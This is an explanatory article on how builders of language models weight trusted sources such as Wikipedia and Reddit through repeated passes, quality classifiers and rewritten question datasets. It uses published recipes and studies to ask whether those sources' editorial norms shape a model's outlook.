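# How giving extra weight to trusted sources in training carries their editors' norms into AI models

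## What does it mean to give trusted text extra weight in training?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from trillions of words of existing writing, and the companies and institutes that build such models give some of that writing extra weight. They repeat sources they trust. They also use trusted text as examples of good writing to train a quality classifier, a small model that scores web pages by how closely they resemble those examples, and they drop the pages that score badly. Late in the process, they bring in annotators, people who write and compare answers, usually for pay.

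Each choice gives influence to a group with its own norms, whether Wikipedia's editors, the voters and moderators of the discussion site Reddit, or the annotators and whoever writes their instructions. Those norms may end up in the model's outlook, meaning the beliefs, framings and value judgements it expresses when nobody has asked it to take a side. This hypothesis depends on some basic facts about how training works.

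### Learning by prediction

CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the process with a nursery rhyme. The model starts from "Mary" and assigns a probability to each word that might follow. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) so that "had" becomes a little more likely next time. It then repeats this with "Mary had". In practice, models predict tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. Training reduces the total error across the whole collection.

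A model learns facts by learning to predict the next word. It can't finish a sentence naming the actress who played Rose in *Titanic* unless it has learned her name. But many sentences have more than one good ending. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", where "right", "around" and "back" all work. A model learns to give each ending a probability that roughly matches how often it appears in the training text. So where writers disagree about how a sentence should continue, the side that supplied more of the text gets more of the probability, at least if nothing earlier in the passage indicates which kind of writer wrote it. This is why giving a source extra weight in training might matter.

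### Mixes, passes and upweighting

Builders gather a large pool of text and then decide how much of each part to use. The resulting training mix is the list of sources and the share of tokens each supplies. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pool of about 9 trillion tokens and a mix of about 6 trillion. A pass, or epoch, is one complete reading of a source. At 3.0 passes, the model trains on each document three times on average, and at 0.5 it trains on about half of the documents.

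Suppose a river floods a small town. A resident writes a blog post blaming the council for neglecting the flood wall, and an encyclopedia article attributes the flood to record rainfall. During training the model reads the post once and the article three times. Every reading adjusts the parameters towards the words on the page, so the rainfall account gets three adjustments and the neglected wall gets one. (The effect is probably less than threefold. By the third reading the model already predicts much of the article, and there is less left to correct.)

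For whole sources the arithmetic is:

share of a source = (its passes × its tokens) ÷ (the sum of passes × tokens over all sources)

Suppose an encyclopedia supplies 10 of every 100 tokens in a collection and the rest of the web supplies 90. If the model trains on everything once, the encyclopedia's share of training is 10%. Training on the encyclopedia three times raises its share to 30 of 120 tokens, or 25%. If training is limited to 100 tokens, those three passes make up 30%, and 20 of the web's 90 tokens are left out.

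Upweighting means giving a source a larger share of training than its size would give it. Discarding half of the web text upweights the encyclopedia, raising its share to about 18% even though the model still trains on it only once. Training on every source three times upweights none of them, because their shares stay the same.

Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, an earlier open collection from the same institute, describe software that gives a source extra weight by reading its files again. Popular text already appears many times on the web because people copy it from site to site. Ettinger and colleagues removed most of this repetition, cutting their web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. They accepted that this lost some information, because heavily copied pages tend to be slightly better. They then repeated the pages that their quality classifier scored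 highly. One of their example curves discards the bottom 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times, so that the top 5% supplies as many tokens as 35% of the pool would in a single reading.

They stopped there because repeating a document more than a few times brings rapidly diminishing returns. To set the shares of sources and topics, they trained many tiny models on different mixes, fitted a statistical model to the results, and picked the mix with the best predicted performance on benchmark tasks. Any shift in outlook would be a side effect, since they chose the mix for test performance.

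### The order of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. For Olmo 3, it used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. According to CSET, a base model's output mirrors the internet text it was trained on, including hate speech.

Mid-training is a short stage after pretraining that uses the same kind of learning on a smaller, more selected collection of text. The term is recent, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition. The paper uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data than pretraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as strengthening particular abilities, such as mathematics and coding,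 without losing the general ones. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens and was followed by a short further stage on long documents. Because mid-training uses less text than pretraining, the same amount of text from one source has more weight in it. A billion tokens would make up about one part in 5,900 of Olmo 3's pretraining and one part in 100 of its mid-training.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with example answers, which the model learns by the same next-token prediction, and then moves on to judgements of answers. These judgements come either as pairs of better and worse responses or through a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it directly shapes how the assistant answers. In principle, it could remove a view that the model learned in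 pretraining, or add one that it didn't.

### Who decides what the text looks like

Editorial governance is the set of rules, roles and procedures a community uses to decide which text to publish, keep, rank or remove. It differs considerably among the sources that model builders use.

Wikipedia has written policies that apply to every article. Under its neutrality rule, editors must represent the significant published views on a subject in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, and a majority of an article's editors can't vote to override the rule.

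A forum decides more through reactions to what people post. According to Reddit's *Content Policy*, moderators shape each community's culture by enforcing its rules, and members shape it implicitly through their votes and discussions. Downvotes move a post down the page without removing it, as *The Federalists of the Internet?*, a law review article on Reddit's moderation, explains, whereas a moderator can remove it. Reddit also has no single rulebook below the company's own policy. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 communities.

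A company that uses annotators to train a model writes the rules itself, since it hires and instructs them and decides how to use their judgements. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset of preferences from 3,603 annotators in five countries, who were asked to go by their own opinions. It notes that "preference" data often comes instead from people applying an external rubric. In that case, the model largely picks up the norms of whoever wrote the rubric. Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's moderators, by contrast, mostly wrote their rules to run a website, without model training in mind.

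### The claim as a chain

The hypothesis has three links:

1. A community's rules shape its text.
2. Builders give that text extra weight.
3. The extra weight shifts the model's outlook.

All of them have to hold for the same community and the same model. Even then, if they hold only weakly, the overall effect could be too small to notice.

The claim that rules shape text would be wrong if people writing under different rules produced the same thing, or if a community changed a rule and its text stayed the same. The obvious rival explanation is that a community's text reflects who its members are. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites survey figures from 2016 in which 71% of Reddit's users were male and 43% called themselves liberal, against 19% conservative. Such a group would probably write differently from the general public under any rules.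 If so, a model trained on its posts might pick up a slant (a measurable lean towards one political side) that has nothing to do with how Reddit is governed.

Records of a model's training data can show whether its builders gave a trusted source extra weight. They did not if the source's share of the mix is no larger than its size would give it, and if they haven't used it as an example of quality or otherwise favoured it. Commercial developers rarely publish enough to check this, as Soldaini and colleagues complain at length. Builders can also weight text without repeating it. Soldaini and colleagues, for example, excluded comments with fewer than three votes and posts that moderators had removed from their own Reddit collection, giving that text a weight of zero based on the forum's own decisions.

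To test whether giving a source extra weight changes a model's outlook, one would need to train two models that differ only in that source's weight, put both through the same post-training, and ask them about contested matters. Matching answers would be evidence against the claim that extra weight carries editors' norms into the model, at least for that source and that amount of weight. This method is called data ablation. Soldaini and colleagues used it to test their curation decisions, training models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens and comparing each altered dataset with a baseline. But they scored the models on abilities such as question answering and commonsense reasoning, so their results don't show how the same changes affected opinions.

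Correlational evidence is easier to find. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classified samples of the training data behind three families of open models and found a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in the data and those of the models on eight policy issues. That is what one would expect if models learn their stances from their training text, but the study did not test the effect of giving any text more weight. Another of its results suggests that upweighting may have little effect. Pretraining collections built by different teams took very similar stances, so the researchers suggest that differences in curation may have only a limited effect on the overall political character of the data. If the web already leans a certain way, repeating one part of it may not change much.

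### Facts, prominence, framing and values

"Outlook" covers several things that a model might take from a source, and they can come apart. The flooded town again:

- **Facts.** The date of the flood and the height of the water. One can ask for them and check the answer.
- **Prominence of topics.** Whether an open question about the flood brings up rainfall, the wall, insurance or the families who moved away, and how much room each gets. Every sentence may be true and the selection still lopsided.
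- **Framing.** Whether the event comes out as a natural disaster or as a failure of maintenance. Two accounts can agree on every fact and differ here.
- **Value judgements.** Whether the council acted wrongly, or whether the town should pay for a new wall.

Each of these needs its own evidence. If a model answers more factual questions correctly after extra passes over an encyclopedia, that shows it learned facts. It may also have learned the editors' sense of what deserves a paragraph, but that has to be measured separately.

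The forms of governance also affect different kinds of content. Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires editors to describe disputes without taking sides, so a model that absorbed the rule perfectly would learn few open value judgements from the articles. It would learn a good deal about prominence, because the rule governs how much space each view deserves. On Reddit, people state value judgements outright and others vote on them. Annotators comparing two answers may be judging accuracy, tone and morals at once, and their preference alone doesn't show which.

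A filter trained to prefer text that resembles trusted sources can strongly favor some topics without favoring accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality classifier that OpenAI had described for its model GPT-3, using Wikipedia, books and popular web pages as the examples of good text, and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Opinion pieces entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than those about food. On news sources with factuality ratings, the classifier's scores did not line up with the ratings.

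Ceron and colleagues tested models on value judgements, which are at the other end of the list. They had the models respond to 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. This measures only the value judgements a model gives when pressed to take a side, not how it would describe childcare policy to a parent who just wanted to know the rules.

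## How often do builders repeat Wikipedia and Reddit text?

In the early 2020s, builders commonly trained on Wikipedia about three times. Recipes published since late 2025 vary more. One includes five passes over English Wikipedia, another includes less than one full pass, and others don't list it as a source. By contrast, builders have mostly used Reddit to find good web pages, and more recently they have had other models turn its threads into quiz questions.

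### Measuring the extra weight

A source's share of training depends on its size as well as its passes. To isolate the builders' choice, divide that share by the one the source would get if the model read the whole collection once. The size cancels out, which leaves:

extra weight = the source's passes ÷ the average number of passes over the whole collection

A result above 1 means the builders upweighted the source. If the result is below 1, the source's share of the data fell, even if training included all of its text.

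*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection from the research group EleutherAI that combines 22 sources, totaling 825 gibibytes of text. (The paper counts bytes instead of tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.) English Wikipedia has 6.38 gibibytes and gets 3.0 passes, so it supplies 19.1 of the 1,254 gibibytes in one full reading of the weighted collection, or 1.53%. With one pass for every source, it would supply 0.77%. Three passes only doubled Wikipedia's share because many other sources also got extra passes, and the average across the collection was 1.52. The ordinary web pages in The Pile got exactly one pass, and their share fell from 27.5% to 18.1%.

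### The recipes of the early 2020s

Gao and colleagues took the idea of repeating better sources from OpenAI. The GPT-3 paper (Brown et al., 2020) lists 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, 2.9 over WebText2, and 0.44 over filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the available tokens but 3% of those used in training. Meta's LLaMA paper (2023) lists 2.45 passes over Wikipedia, which made up 4.5% of the training mix, compared with roughly 1.1 passes over most of the web text.

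WebText2 consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to, so Reddit's voters helped choose the text but mostly didn't write it. Gao and colleagues built an open counterpart, OpenWebText2, and used a link's net upvotes as a sign of the page's quality. Two passes raised OpenWebText2's share of the Pile from 7.6% to 10.0%, more than six times Wikipedia's. Repeating a collection like this gives extra weight to the voters' taste in other people's writing. The Pile has no separate source of Reddit comments, so a model would have to learn how Redditors talk to each other in some other way.

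The Dolma collection did include text from Reddit itself. Soldaini and colleagues count 89 billion tokens of it out of 3,059 billion (2.9%), compared with 4.3 billion (0.14%) for Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. These counts are before any weighting, so a builder who used each source once would train on about twenty times as much Reddit text as Wikipedia and Wikibooks text.

### Less than one pass in Olmo 3

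For Olmo 3's pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues had 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks and used 2.51 billion, or 0.68 passes through the text. Those tokens made up 0.04% of the 5.93-trillion-token mix. They left out more than a third of the encyclopedia documents. The copy dates from March 2023, so the text was already old when the model came out.

They did repeat other sources. Dividing the tokens used by the tokens available gives about 4.5 passes for web pages about mathematics, 3.0 for program code and 2.4 for research papers with their original mathematical notation. The average over the whole pool was 0.64 passes, so the encyclopedias got 1.07 times the average weight, which is almost no extra weight.

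Encyclopedias make up so little of Olmo 3's pretraining mix partly because Ettinger and colleagues chose the weights of sources by predicted benchmark scores. They also held that a small source can't do much in pretraining, however valuable it is, and is better saved for mid-training. They are right that the encyclopedias are small. Even seven passes over them, the most the team would consider for any source, would have made up only 0.44% of the mix. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly a twentieth of Olmo 3's pretraining, and Wikipedia has not grown twentyfold since, so the same number of passes over it now makes up a smaller share of training.

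### The repetition curve

Most of Olmo 3's repetition of web text depends on a page's score rather than on which site it came from. The builders sort web pages into 24 topics, and each topic into 20 bands by the score of their quality classifier. For each topic they then look for a curve that gives the number of passes at each quality percentile x, where 0 is the worst page and 1 the best:

passes(x) = 0 when x is below 0.4

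passes(x) = C × (x − 0.4)^p × e^(λ(x − 0.4)) when x is 0.4 or more

The software searches for values of C, p and λ that meet three conditions. The area under the curve must equal the number of tokens wanted from the topic divided by the number available. The top 5% of pages must average no more than seven passes. The curve must never slope downwards, so that a page with a better score never gets fewer passes.

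In the simplest case, with p = 1 and λ = 0, the area condition makes C about 5.6 for a topic that has to supply exactly as many tokens as it contains. A page in the middle of the ranking gets 0.56 passes on average, and the top band gets 3.2. If the builders want more tokens from the topic, the curve rises, and the best pages may reach the limit of seven passes.

Ettinger and colleagues compared the curve, which repeats the best pages most, with flat cuts, which keep the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% of pages and repeat them all equally. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and scored them in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. The curve reached 1.000 on question answering, against 1.031 for the best flat cut, and 0.719 on code, against 0.880. So repeating the best pages most seems to help on the abilities they cared about.

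For the hypothesis, this moves the extra weight to a different place. A web page can get seven passes while a Wikipedia article gets fewer than one on average, and the classifier decides which pages those are. (Its examples of good writing include answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so Reddit hasn't left the picture.)

### Both sources return as questions and answers

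In mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues reused Wikipedia and Reddit text after having other models rewrite it. For a dataset called Reddit-to-Flashcards, they picked Reddit communities on academic subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turn post-and-comment pairs into multiple-choice questions in seven formats. For Wiki-to-RCQA (reading comprehension questions and answers), they had Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B Instruct write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. The prompts set constraints modelled on earlier projects' instructions to human annotators.

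Reddit-to-Flashcards supplies 5.9% of the 100-billion-token mid-training mix, and Wiki-to-RCQA supplies 3.0%. Wikipedia's share is about 70 times the encyclopedias' share of pretraining, while Reddit was not a separate source in pretraining. The increase is much smaller in tokens, since Wiki-to-RCQA contributes 3.0 billion and the original encyclopedias contributed 2.51 billion. Across both stages, each community supplies roughly a thousandth of the training text. Which comparison matters depends on how much more a token influences the model late in training.

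The builders repeated neither dataset. They used 5.9 billion of the 21.6 billion tokens of Reddit flashcards they generated, or 27%, and 71% of the Wikipedia questions. The Reddit material made up a large share of the mix because the mix was small.

It's far from clear how much of a community's norms would survive this. Suppose someone on Reddit asks why the town flooded, and a sarcastic comment blames the council for neglecting the wall. A rewritten version might ask for the main cause of the flood and mark "poor maintenance" as the correct option. The sarcasm has gone, and so have the replies that disagreed. There is little room for them anyway, since the average flashcard document is 58 tokens long. But the commenter's claim has survived, and it now has the form of a fact with an answer key. Rewriting could strip a community's manners and harden its opinions at the same time. (The choice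 of academic communities probably reduces the number of cases like this one.)

With Wikipedia, the risk is instead that questions written about a passage lose its editors' judgement about how much space each view deserves. Their judgement about what deserves a mention carries over, because the questions can only cover what they included. But a model that writes one question about a long paragraph and one about a single dissenting sentence gives the two equal space. It can also drop an attribution, so that "engineers blamed the rainfall" becomes a question whose answer is "rainfall".

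The rewriting model may also add its own habits. Ettinger and colleagues tested each dataset by training a model on 10 billion tokens, about half from that dataset and the rest from the web, and comparing it with a model trained only on web text. The flashcards added 3 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the Wikipedia questions added nearly 2 points on a group of question-answering tests. Like the tests on Dolma, these measured only abilities.

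### Repeating what the web already repeats

*K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open 70-billion-parameter model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a different rule. The model's builders removed duplicates from their web collection, as Ettinger and colleagues did, but recorded how many copies each page had and used that count to decide how often to repeat the page. A page with 2 to 5 copies gets a weight of 3, one with 6 to 100 gets 5, one with 101 to 1,000 gets 8, and one with more than 1,000 gets 10.

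The builders give more weight to pages with more copies because a page that stays online for years, and so appears in many crawls, is probably worth something. They call this an indirect signal and use a few fixed levels instead of the exact count. They have reason to be careful, because they found that the largest groups of near-identical pages usually contain disclaimers, terms and conditions and similar templates. Little of that text entered the mix, where pages with more than 1,000 copies make up less than 0.01% even with the highest weight. The rule matters much more for pages with fewer copies, since pages with at least two supply about 65% of the mix's English web text, excluding the synthetic questions built on it.

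Anyone who keeps a page online or copies it to another site influences these weights, usually without knowing it, but no community's editors set them.

The duplicate rule gives Wikipedia almost no extra weight, but the mix does so in another way. Wikipedia articles, in 323 language editions, supply 0.90% of the mix. A further 0.88% comes from a set called Wikipedia-Extended, which the builders included because they wanted long documents. It repeats each article and adds the opening summaries of the articles it links to, so an article that a thousand others link to would have its summary repeated a thousand times. This gives extra weight to the subjects that Wikipedia's editors link to most, and it wouldn't show up in a simple count of passes over Wikipedia.

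### Mixes published in 2026

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives the year's most detailed accounting of repetition. The plan for its model, Soofi S, included five passes over English Wikipedia in the main pretraining phase, or 50 billion tokens and 0.22% of the pool. The second phase, which used a selected mix much like mid-training, added two more passes, making up 0.32% of that mix. The run used about 20 trillion of the 23 trillion tokens prepared for the first phase and went through the second phase's mix slightly more than once, so the model probably trained on each English article between six and seven times. German Wikipedia got two passes in the first phase and one in the second, although the builders deliberately favoured German.

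Those figures leave out some Wikipedia-like text. Soofi S also made five passes over a large synthetic dataset that includes encyclopedic content rewritten in Wikipedia's style. That dataset makes up 5.9% of the first phase, although much of it is mathematics and science problems. The second phase includes 25.8 billion tokens of questions and answers from Olmo 3's mid-training pool. Reddit-to-Flashcards and Wiki-to-RCQA add up to exactly that amount, so these are presumably the same two datasets, this time used in full. Soofi S's instruction data therefore probably includes Reddit text that the Olmo 3 team rewrote.

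NVIDIA's general rule in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is to give similar weight to sources of similar estimated quality and more weight to better ones. For the last 6% of training, NVIDIA switches to a mix of mainly high-quality sources and names Wikipedia as an example. Droste and colleagues list Wikipedia's share of the mix as 0.6% before the switch and 1.3% after it. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) repeats the rule and again names Wikipedia. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the switch comes much earlier, after about 75% of pretraining.

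The Nemotron models also train on Reddit, which is grouped with two other collections in a category called Crawl++. One of these is OpenWebText, an open imitation of the set of web pages OpenAI had selected through Reddit links. Crawl++ made up 2.9% of the training mix in Nemotron 3 Nano's first phase. Droste and colleagues borrowed much of the recipe but left out Crawl++.

Small research models can use quite different mixes. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a mix of about 60 billion tokens in which Reddit supplies 11.9% and Wikipedia 6.0%. Even the largest model trained on only 50 billion tokens, less than one pass through the mix. The shares are high because the researchers took only 24 billion tokens from their main web source. A mix like this contains proportionally far more Reddit text than any of the large recipes here.

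Other builders do not list Wikipedia separately in their training data. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose training outsiders can audit in full. The model uses two sources of web pages, one of code and one of mathematical and scientific text. It makes 0.89 passes over each and sees no document twice. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists web pages, PDFs, code, mathematics and instruction data. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) groups encyclopedia text with news and articles in a row labelled "Etc.", so outsiders cannot work out how much weight the encyclopedia text gets.

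### Is Wikipedia upweighted in every known mix?

People often say so. Five of these recipes give enough figures to check.

| Recipe | Wikipedia's passes | Share of the mix | Extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.4 | 3% | about 5 |
| The Pile (Gao and colleagues) | 3.0 | 1.53% | 2.0 |
| LLaMA | 2.45 | 4.5% | more than 2 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining (Ettinger and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.04% | 1.1 |
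| Soofi S, first phase (Droste and colleagues) | 5 (planned) | 0.22% | 3.5 |

The claim isn't true of every mix. OPEN-1B and EngGPT2 don't have Wikipedia as a separate source, and Olmo 3's pretraining gives it about the share its size would. But none of the five mixes gives Wikipedia clearly less than its size would. The table also shows that the number of passes alone is a poor guide to Wikipedia's share. Soofi S has the most passes over Wikipedia but the second-smallest share, because its collection is so large.

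All of these figures start from the builders' own pool, after they have discarded most of the web. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents, of which 3.15 billion, about one in 80, reached the pretraining mix. Nearly two in three of their encyclopedia documents did. Much of the discarded web text was spam or duplicates, which nobody would want a model to read in proportion, but measured against the web as crawled, even Olmo 3 strongly favours Wikipedia. People who say that builders always upweight Wikipedia may mean this, and would then be closer to right. Wikipedia's separate entry may also understate how much of it a model reads, since web collections can contain copies of its articles.

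No recipe that reports the number of passes over Reddit's own posts shows a builder training on them more than once. The repeated material is web pages that Redditors linked to. The Nemotron figures cover a combined category, so they don't show whether Reddit posts were repeated.

All of this concerns builders who publish their recipes. OpenAI published GPT-3's table in 2020, but its 2023 GPT-4 report left out how it built the dataset. *K2-V2* calls the data behind frontier models "black boxes", and Droste and colleagues complain that even most releases with downloadable weights come with little more than a total token count. To check a closed model, one would need to know the size of each source, how many times the model read it and at what stage, and where any rewritten text came from. Soofi S's accounts don't include model-written questions about Wikipedia passages under "Wiki", so a laboratory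 could publish an accurate figure for Wikipedia and still leave out much of what its model learned from it.

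## Who decides what a quality filter counts as good writing?

A quality filter learns from examples of good text, and whoever chooses those examples mostly decides what it counts as good writing. In 2020 the usual examples were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Since 2024, some builders have turned to upvoted Reddit answers or to ratings by another language model. They judge a filter by how well models trained on the pages it keeps do on tests.

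### Building the classifier

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, describe an open testbed for comparing training sets, usually called DCLM. Their recipe for a classifier has five steps:

1. Collect 200,000 examples of good text, the positive examples.
2. Draw 200,000 ordinary web pages at random as negative examples. Nobody judges these pages, and some of them are probably excellent.
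3. Train a small program to tell the two sets apart by their words and pairs of neighbouring words.
4. Run it on every page in the collection. A page's score is the estimated probability that it belongs with the positive examples.
5. Keep the 10% of pages with the highest scores and discard the rest.

Other developers use the scores less bluntly. OpenAI sampled pages for GPT-3 according to their scores, and the Olmo 3 team also repeats the top pages.

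GPT-3's classifier is a logistic regression, which is simple enough to write down:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a constant + the sum of the weights of the words on the page

Training tends to give a word a positive weight if it is more common in the good examples than in ordinary web text, and a negative weight if it is rarer. In the flooded town example, suppose the constant is zero and the weights are 1.2 for "rainfall", 0.5 for "council", −0.9 for "my" and −1.3 for "honestly". The encyclopedia article contains "rainfall" and "council", so z is 1.7 and the score is 0.85. The resident's blog post contains "council", "my" and "honestly", so z is −1.7 and the score is 0.15, whether or not the resident is right about the flood wall.

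In this way, a filter applies a community's taste to pages its members never saw. Wikipedia's editors have no say over the resident's blog, but if the filter uses their articles as examples of good writing, the blog's chances of being kept depend on how much the resident writes like them. Li and colleagues began with 200 billion web documents and used 200,000 examples to set the standard for everything that survived the earlier cleaning.

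A classifier of this kind can pick up an editorial norm only if the norm affects word choice. Wikipedia's editors have to rely on published sources, and a classifier can learn the sober tone that tends to go with that, but it can't check the sources. A page that copies the tone and invents the facts could therefore score just as well.

### Where the examples come from

OpenAI trained GPT-3's quality filter to recognise good writing using examples from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit that included many newspaper articles. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the websites in an open imitation of WebText supplied 75% of its documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top. A filter trained on WebText therefore gives higher scores to text that resembles what newspaper editors publish and Redditors share. Meta's LLaMA classifier used web pages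 cited by Wikipedia articles as its examples, which gave weight to Wikipedia editors' judgement of sources instead of their own writing.

In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) attribute builders' use of Wikipedia as a reference for quality to its encyclopedic subject matter and its "culture of rigorous community moderation". But they show that this reputation doesn't hold in every language. Across the non-English editions, 28% of articles were near-copies of others, largely in editions written mostly by bots. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles when the researchers removed exact duplicates, many of which contained only the Yoruba word for "reference". A builder who used that edition as the standard would be training a classifier to favor such pages.

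Li and colleagues tried positive examples in the form of questions and answers. Half come from OpenHermes 2.5, a dataset of instructions and responses for training assistants. The rest come from the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), which Ettinger and colleagues also use, along with chat datasets, for Olmo 3's classifier. Li and colleagues joined each ELI5 question to its top-voted answer, taking the longer one if two answers tied. They required a score of at least 5 for the answer, at least 0 for the question, and at least three comments in all. Here votes select the text that the classifier learns from, whereas in WebText they selected links to other people's writing.

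In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used a language model's ratings instead of a trusted source to select web pages. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small model to predict these ratings and ran it on 15 trillion tokens of web text. Their dataset FineWeb-Edu keeps the pages with a predicted rating of 3 or more, which contain 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of the total. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), the report on a later web dataset, so lowering the threshold by one point adds about 4 trillion tokens.

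The standard in this case is a page of instructions to Llama 3. A web page earns one point for basic information on educational topics and can earn a third if it introduces ideas "relevant to school curricula". The fifth point is for outstanding pages perfectly suited to primary or grade school. The researchers chose this level to stop Llama 3 from favouring highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers. A few people wrote the rule, and Llama 3 applied it using whatever notion of education it had learned from Meta's training. The small model reproduces Llama 3's ratings fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed pages and false alarms) of 82%. But the researchers treated those ratings as correct, so the figure doesn't show whether a teacher would agree with them.

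The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers often give high ratings to pages from different websites. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), NVIDIA's report on a web dataset, compares them on a single web crawl. Of the top 1,000 websites for each classifier's high-quality pages, only 368 are on both lists. NVIDIA combined several classifiers to miss fewer good pages.

### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Web pages seldom include facts about their authors, so it is hard to tell whose writing a filter removes. Gururangan and colleagues studied American high school newspapers because they could use each school's address to match it to public statistics. They collected 1.95 million articles from 2,483 schools that used the same website template, then kept 910,000 articles from 1,410 high schools, published between 2010 and 2019.

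They scored these with their rebuilt GPT-3 filter, which could tell trusted-source text from ordinary web text about 92% of the time.

For 968 of the schools, they compared the newspaper's average score with facts about the school and its area. Schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban places scored higher, as did larger schools and public ones. Each of these differences held when the researchers controlled for the others, but each was modest:

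- An increase of 14 percentage points in the urban share of the county's population went with a score one point higher.
- So did an increase of 17 percentage points in the share of local adults with a college degree.
- Doubling the median home value also added about a point, and so did quadrupling the number of students.

Together, these differences could put a large school in a rich, educated city well above a small one in a poor rural county. But all the factors combined explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and the comparison doesn't control for what the students wrote about. Topic matters much more to a single article's score. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about sports scored 25 points higher than those about food, and the gap was even larger for pieces about Trump and the election. If city newspapers run more national politics, topic could explain some of the difference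 between places.

The researchers also tried adding the Republican share of the county's 2016 presidential vote. It had a strong negative association with the score, equivalent to a drop of 4.6 points from a county that voted 30% Republican to one that voted 70%. Home values and rural location then stopped being significant. This is suggestive evidence that a filter can introduce a political slant, but Republican voting and rural location overlap so much that the data can't really separate them. The researchers preferred to explain the scores by wealth and geography because they doubted that parents' votes have much effect on how students write.

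They then compared the filter with three human standards of quality. One was the factual reliability of news outlets, which made no significant difference to the filter's scores. An article suggesting that a global elite wants to "cull the masses" scored 0.98, while a school newspaper's interview with a graduating student, who advised younger students to drink lots of coffee and hand in their work, scored 0.001.

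They also scored 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign learners. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while those on whether to travel in a group with a guide averaged 0.05. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning nonfiction and novels, and lower even than fan fiction.

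The filter may still have done its job, which was to remove boilerplate, spam and the like. Most of its results are what one would expect from a program that compares word counts with those of encyclopedias, books and news. A poem looks unlike all three, and a conspiracy article that cites birth statistics looks a lot like news.

### Whose pages other filters remove

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) looked beyond school newspapers, a narrow kind of text, to the wider web. They collected 10.3 million descriptions from pages where website owners introduce themselves, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and countries, and applied ten filters to another page from each site. Four of the filters were classifiers that differed only in their examples of good text: Wikipedia, the pages Wikipedia cites, pages linked from Reddit, and the GPT-3 mix.

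They found that some of these classifiers in effect select by topic, and so remove pages by people in different occupations at different rates. This agrees with the school results and suggests that choosing the examples is a decision about subject matter as much as style.

Filters without any examples have uneven effects too. Lucy and colleagues also tested a set of fixed rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, which remove pages for things like being too short, repeating themselves or containing too many symbols. The rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion, against 19% from sites about law, and 42% of pages by jewellery designers, against 16% by counsellors. When the researchers read some of the pages in heavily filtered groups, they found lists of product names and specifications whose originals had probably relied on pictures. The rates for world regions ranged only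 from 26% to 31%. At least for these rules, what a site is about matters much more than where its owner lives. (Filters that check whether a page is in English are a different matter, and can drop English pages from countries where people mix languages.)

FineWeb-Edu's classifier also changes the mix of topics. Penedo and colleagues compared the subjects of 50,000 documents from before filtering with those of 50,000 from after. The filtered set had a larger share of documents on education and on history, culture and politics, and a smaller share on business and law, on entertainment, and on travel and property. Training on more pages about history and politics could affect a model's outlook by making those topics more prominent, even if the pages have no slant.

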